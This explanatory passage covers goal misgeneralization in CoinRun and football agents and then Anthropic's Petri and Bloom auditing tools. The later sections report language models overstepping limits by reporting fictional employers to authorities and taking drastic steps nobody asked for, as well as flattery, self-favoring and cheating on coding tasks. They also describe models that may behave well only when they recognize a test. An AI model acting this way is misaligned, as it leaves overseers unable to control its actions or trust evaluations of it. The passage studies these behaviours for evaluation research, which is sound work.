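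They then tested these agents, and others trained on five of the simulator's own drills, from changed starting positions. They kept the formation and the other players' behavior, but either spread the players over wider regions or mirrored the formation to the other side of the field. In a drill called Pass and Shoot, the agent scored about 0.6 on the side where it had trained and failed on the other. Poor vision cannot explain the failure, because the agent receives a small map showing the players and the ball. The test shows that the agent depends on the side of the field, but because mirroring moves every player at once, it does not show which player's position matters.

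The defending agents lost less on the changed positions. Azad and colleagues suspect this is because the defensive drills varied the starting positions more during training. But the drills also differ in the task, and a defending agent keeps its score of 0 whenever the attackers waste their chance. Training agents on the same drill, once with narrow starting regions and once with wide ones, would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include this comparison.

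The researchers also examined an agent that came with the simulator. It had trained on full games of eleven against eleven, which it won by 6.99 goals on average. They wrote a scenario with unmarked teammates near the opponents' goal, to see whether the agent would pass to them. The simulator's built-in players ran toward the ball instead of staying open, so the researchers programmed the teammates to wait near the goal without going offside. The agent's average goal difference in this scenario was 0.1. After five million more time steps of training on a mirror image of the scenario, it averaged 0.67 on the original.

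The drop from 6.99 to 0.1 looks larger than it is because, according to the paper's appendix, the scenarios end at the first goal. The best possible score was therefore 1, whereas the agent sometimes scored 14 goals in a full game. The gain from 0.1 to 0.67 is more informative because the agent had trained only on the mirrored positions and can't have memorized the ones in the test. The result doesn't show whether the agent now looks for open teammates everywhere on the field, and the researchers don't say whether it still wins full games by seven goals.

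Scenic programs can also supply examples for an agent to copy. For five drills that were hard for agents, Azad and colleagues wrote simple policies with random choices, such as dribbling toward the goal or passing first. They trained an agent to imitate 8,000 samples from each policy before the usual reinforcement learning. This led to clearly better play in three drills and similar play in the other two.

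### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing trained agents. The character starts at the far left of a level and the only coin is at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. The agent earns a reward only for taking the coin. The game generates each level from a seed, so researchers can make as many as they like.

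*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of a game, with a coin at the end of each level. By the end of training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Testers of learned drivers also have to distinguish a driver that follows the wrong cue from one that lacks a skill.

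Langosco and colleagues don't describe their experiment in the terms of driving tests, but it translates easily into a logical scenario:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Training levels | One concrete test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | any seed | 100,000 seeds | seed 4,217 |
| Coin's position along the level (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0 to 1 | always 1 | 0.4 |
| Coin's height | any platform the character can reach | fixed by the end of the level | upper platform |

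Written this way, the flaw in the training levels is obvious. They cover the layouts very well and the coin's position not at all. A tester who counted only different levels would report 100,000 of them. By Paracosm's measure of coverage, the largest gap with no tests in it, the gap for the coin's position would be the whole range. (A coin must be reachable, so its position still depends somewhat on the layout, as a `require` statement in Scenic can tie two factors together.)

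Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. The agents then went for the coin far more often in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. With 100,000 training levels, 2,000 in which the two goals differ were enough to change the agents' behavior, even though the goals coincided in the other 98,000.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a different kind of variation. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that more variation was needed in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, but the mouse kept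 relying on location until the region was quite large. How much variation an agent needs therefore depends on the game, so a tester can't assume that 2% or 20% will be enough in another one.

### How much ten levels can tell

The moved coin works as a test because the two possible goals predict different results. Suppose that an agent that heads for the coin takes it in 90% of the levels with a moved coin, and fails in the rest because it dies or gets stuck. An agent that heads for the end takes the coin in 30% of them, because the coin sometimes lies on its way. These rates are invented. If a tester runs ten such levels and the agent takes three coins, the result favors the second kind of agent by

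(0.3 / 0.9)³ × (0.7 / 0.1)⁷ = 823,543 / 27 ≈ 30,500 to 1

An agent that heads for the coin is three times as likely to take each coin as one that heads for the end, and one-seventh as likely to miss it. A tester who had been 99% sure that the agent was heading for the coin would now have to accept odds of about 300 to 1 against this.

Now suppose that the coin is at the end of the level and both agents take it 95% of the time. Either result is then equally likely under both goals, so the factor for each level is 1, and the product stays 1 for any number of levels. Such levels are still useful for measuring how often the agent dies on the way.

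The invented rates make the test look easier than it is. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it took the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that chose at random among three ways of moving right took it in 55.5%, so running to the end collects many coins by accident. With so many levels, the 3.6-point difference isn't chance. The researchers attribute it to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right wall while the coin lies behind it.

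Two of the five researchers, including Armstrong, work for Aligned AI, and the study tests a proprietary method for correcting such goals. In the best version, the software found two possible goals that fitted the training data, and a person chose between them. After a little more training, this agent took the coin in 71.7% of the levels. Of the agents with published rates, it comes closest to seeking the coin, although a better player would probably collect it more often.

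The next table compares four designs. The last column shows roughly how many levels a tester needs before the odds typically reach 30,000 to 1, if the agent really heads for the end.

| Where the coin lies | Coin-seeking agent takes it | End-seeking agent takes it | Levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end (invented rates) | 95% | 95% | no number is enough |
| Anywhere (invented rates) | 90% | 30% | 10 |
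| Off the route to the end (invented rates) | 90% | 5% | 5 |
| Anywhere (rates of Armstrong and colleagues) | 71.7% | 59.1% | 285 |

With the measured rates, six coins in ten levels would favor the end-seeking agent by only 1.4 to 1. A tester can get stronger evidence by placing the coin off the route, such as on a side platform. The tester has to choose these spots from the layout alone, because selecting levels where the agent had already missed the coin would bias the test toward misses.

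Langosco and colleagues include a more general version of this argument in their definition of goal misgeneralization. The probability of a goal R after seeing the agent's path τ is proportional to

p(τ | R) × η(R)

where p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with goal R would take that path, and η(R) is the probability the tester gave to the goal beforehand. They also compare the path with what "devices" would do, by which they mean simple policies that react to what is in front of them without aiming at anything. They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the possible goals are the squares themselves. Paths to the wrong square came out as goal-directed with a probability of 99.99%, while the paths of a policy that had memorized one route and wandered when it lost its way got only 6.7%. In larger games, the researchers write, it is hard to list the possible goals sensibly,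 and the calculation quickly becomes too long.

### Goals that the moved coin cannot separate

The comparison also covers only the goals somebody thought of. An agent that keeps moving right and one that heads for the wall at the end behave alike even when the coin moves, since the wall is always on the right. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall."

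The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and across 950 images its estimates showed no discernible difference based on whether a coin was visible. The actor nevertheless ran on through the wall. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong about its behavior.

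In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze could choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Neither choice is wrong in itself, because the training reward never determined whether color or shape mattered. The designers had to decide which mattered and then include mazes that showed it.

### Scenarios made of words

For a language model, a scenario consists of instructions, messages, documents and tool results. Wording can't be given a numeric range, and there is no agreed list of the other parameters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released two tools that let a language model fill in the scenario. Anthropic doesn't compare them to scenario languages for driving, but the tester's input resembles a functional scenario because it leaves out the parameter values.

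Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) starts from a "seed instruction." One example describes a financial firm whose files reveal that the target model will get new instructions tomorrow to favor risky investments for all clients. An auditor model plays the user and the tools, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user. For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

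While reading the results, the researchers noticed that models sometimes reported their fictional employers to the authorities. They identified four features of the scenario that might matter, and varied them:

- **Independence.** Models that worked on their own toward a goal in conflict with the wrongdoing were much more likely to report it than models that answered to a user, who usually just told the user.
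- **The bosses' involvement.** Models contacted outside authorities when the leadership was clearly implicated, and otherwise tended to raise the matter inside the company.
- **Suspicious remarks.** A line such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" had a measurable effect on only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Real wrongdoing.** Removing it lowered the rate of reporting but not to zero. In one scenario, a company dumped clean water into the ocean, and its files said that this was safe but should stay "under wraps."

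The clean-water test has the same structure as the moved-coin test, though Anthropic doesn't draw the parallel. In most stories about corporate crime, secrecy and harm occur together, so we can't tell from a model's reports which one it responds to. The clean-water test keeps the secrecy but removes the harm. Since some models still reported the company, Anthropic concludes that they respond partly to the shape of the story.

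This evidence is weaker than that from CoinRun because the auditor improvises. Two conversations that should differ only in whether the water is clean may also differ in the length of the emails or the tone of the user. Petri can give tighter control if the seed instruction prescribes every step. In one experiment, the auditor asked a logic question, rewrote the model's reasoning to imply the opposite answer, and had the model answer again from the altered reasoning, with everything before the reasoning unchanged. Models stuck to their first answer more often on easy questions, which suggests that they depended less on their written reasoning for those questions.

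### How well the generators measure

Petri is a tool for exploration, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. The tester describes the behavior. One model works out what to look for and invents scenarios that might elicit the behavior. Another model runs the scenarios with the target, and a judge scores each conversation. The main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. A diversity setting determines how many scenarios are new and how many are variants. At 0.2, fifty tests consist of ten new scenarios and four variants of each.

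To validate Bloom on models with known behavior, the researchers used system prompts to create ten versions of a model, each with its own quirk, such as flattery or growing ever more enthusiastic. They ran 50 conversations with each version and with the original. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the conversations and found that the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

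This test was fairly easy because the researchers used the same description of each quirk to instruct the altered model and to start Bloom's search. A quirk that arose during training would come with no such description.

They also checked the judge, which plays the same role as the specification in a driving test. On 40 conversations that people had scored by hand, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 when Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge and 0.75 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. The judge and the people agreed most at the two ends of the scale. In the Petri study, judges sometimes disagreed systematically. GPT-5, itself an OpenAI model, tended to score OpenAI's models as better behaved than the other judges did.

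When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, the scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages. This is partly because a scenario can average 1 out of 10 only if every run scores 1. Still, a single run is a poor guide to a middling scenario's average, as with the marginal cases on the GoMentum test track.

Neither tool gives a failure rate that holds outside the test. In a driving test, the tester can at least estimate how often real cars cut in at 10 meters and correct the result for it. Gupta and colleagues write that they generally don't know how common a behavior is in real use, and nobody has a distribution of the situations in which people will put a model. The mix of generated scenarios also changes with the model that writes them. When the researchers asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones and Grok 4 wrote more that leaned toward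 the Democrats. The scores also depend on the model that plays the scenarios. With GPT-5 in that role, the altered model with growing enthusiasm scored only 1 point above the original, against about 6 points with the others.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. Anthropic says that Petri's scores are mainly useful for ranking, since the absolute values depend on how many seed instructions could bring out the behavior at all. In Bloom's test of whether models favor themselves when they judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models in almost every configuration, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much reasoning the researchers allowed the evaluating model.

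### Models that recognize a test

A language model may also notice that it is in a test. In one Petri conversation, the messages were dated 2024, and a model trained on later data could work out that they weren't live. The auditor's style is another clue. Compared with people in a public collection of chats, the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

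Test recognition creates the same problem as the coin at the end of the level, although the comparison does not appear in these sources. Suppose one model always behaves well and another reliably behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Both models are expected to behave well in every test the second one recognizes, so if the odds between them start at 1 to 1, they stay there however many such tests are run. Only tests that the second model mistakes for real use can help tell the models apart. If it has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each of those, and it mistakes 5 of 100 tests for real use, there is a 59% chance that the tester sees no misbehavior. That chance falls to 3% if it mistakes 33 of them.

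One way to measure realism is to show a judge model a test conversation and a real one and ask which is real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test half the time. Anthropic tried this with tests from its tool Petri that tempt a coding agent to cheat on its task, and the judge picked the test 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor, the model that runs the test, had real system prompts, tools and code. An add-on called Dish now runs tests inside the software that surrounds a model in ordinary use. Anthropic announced Dish with the third version of Petri, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would see the tool's results as neutral.

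Some signs of a test can't be removed without changing what is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates accidental giveaways, such as inconsistent tool results, from those that belong to the test, such as giving a model unusual authority or access to secrets. To reduce the accidental ones, Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, Claude models said they were in a test 47% less often at the median. Anthropic has no firm evidence about cases in which a model noticed the test but didn't say so.

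A simpler method is to discard the conversations in which the model recognized the test. Gupta and colleagues found that doing so slightly raised the measured rate of self-favoring in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if a model is most suspicious when the temptation is strongest, discarding these conversations removes the strongest temptations from the results, and the remaining conversations no longer represent the scenarios the tester designed.

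Greater realism can also lower the measured rate of a behavior because models miss the opportunity for it. With both changes in Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the conversations, the researchers thought some models had probably missed the opportunities, which now came later and among more routine material.
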